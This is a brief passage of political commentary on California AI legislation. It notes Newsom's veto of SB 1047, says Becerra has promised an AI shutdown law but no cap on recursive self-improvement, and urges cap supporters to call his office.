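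The governor can still veto a bill after it passes, as Newsom did with SB 1047, and more calls to legislators would not have given him a reason to sign it. Becerra has promised a shutdown law but not a cap on recursive self-improvement, so supporters of a cap have good reason to call his office too.
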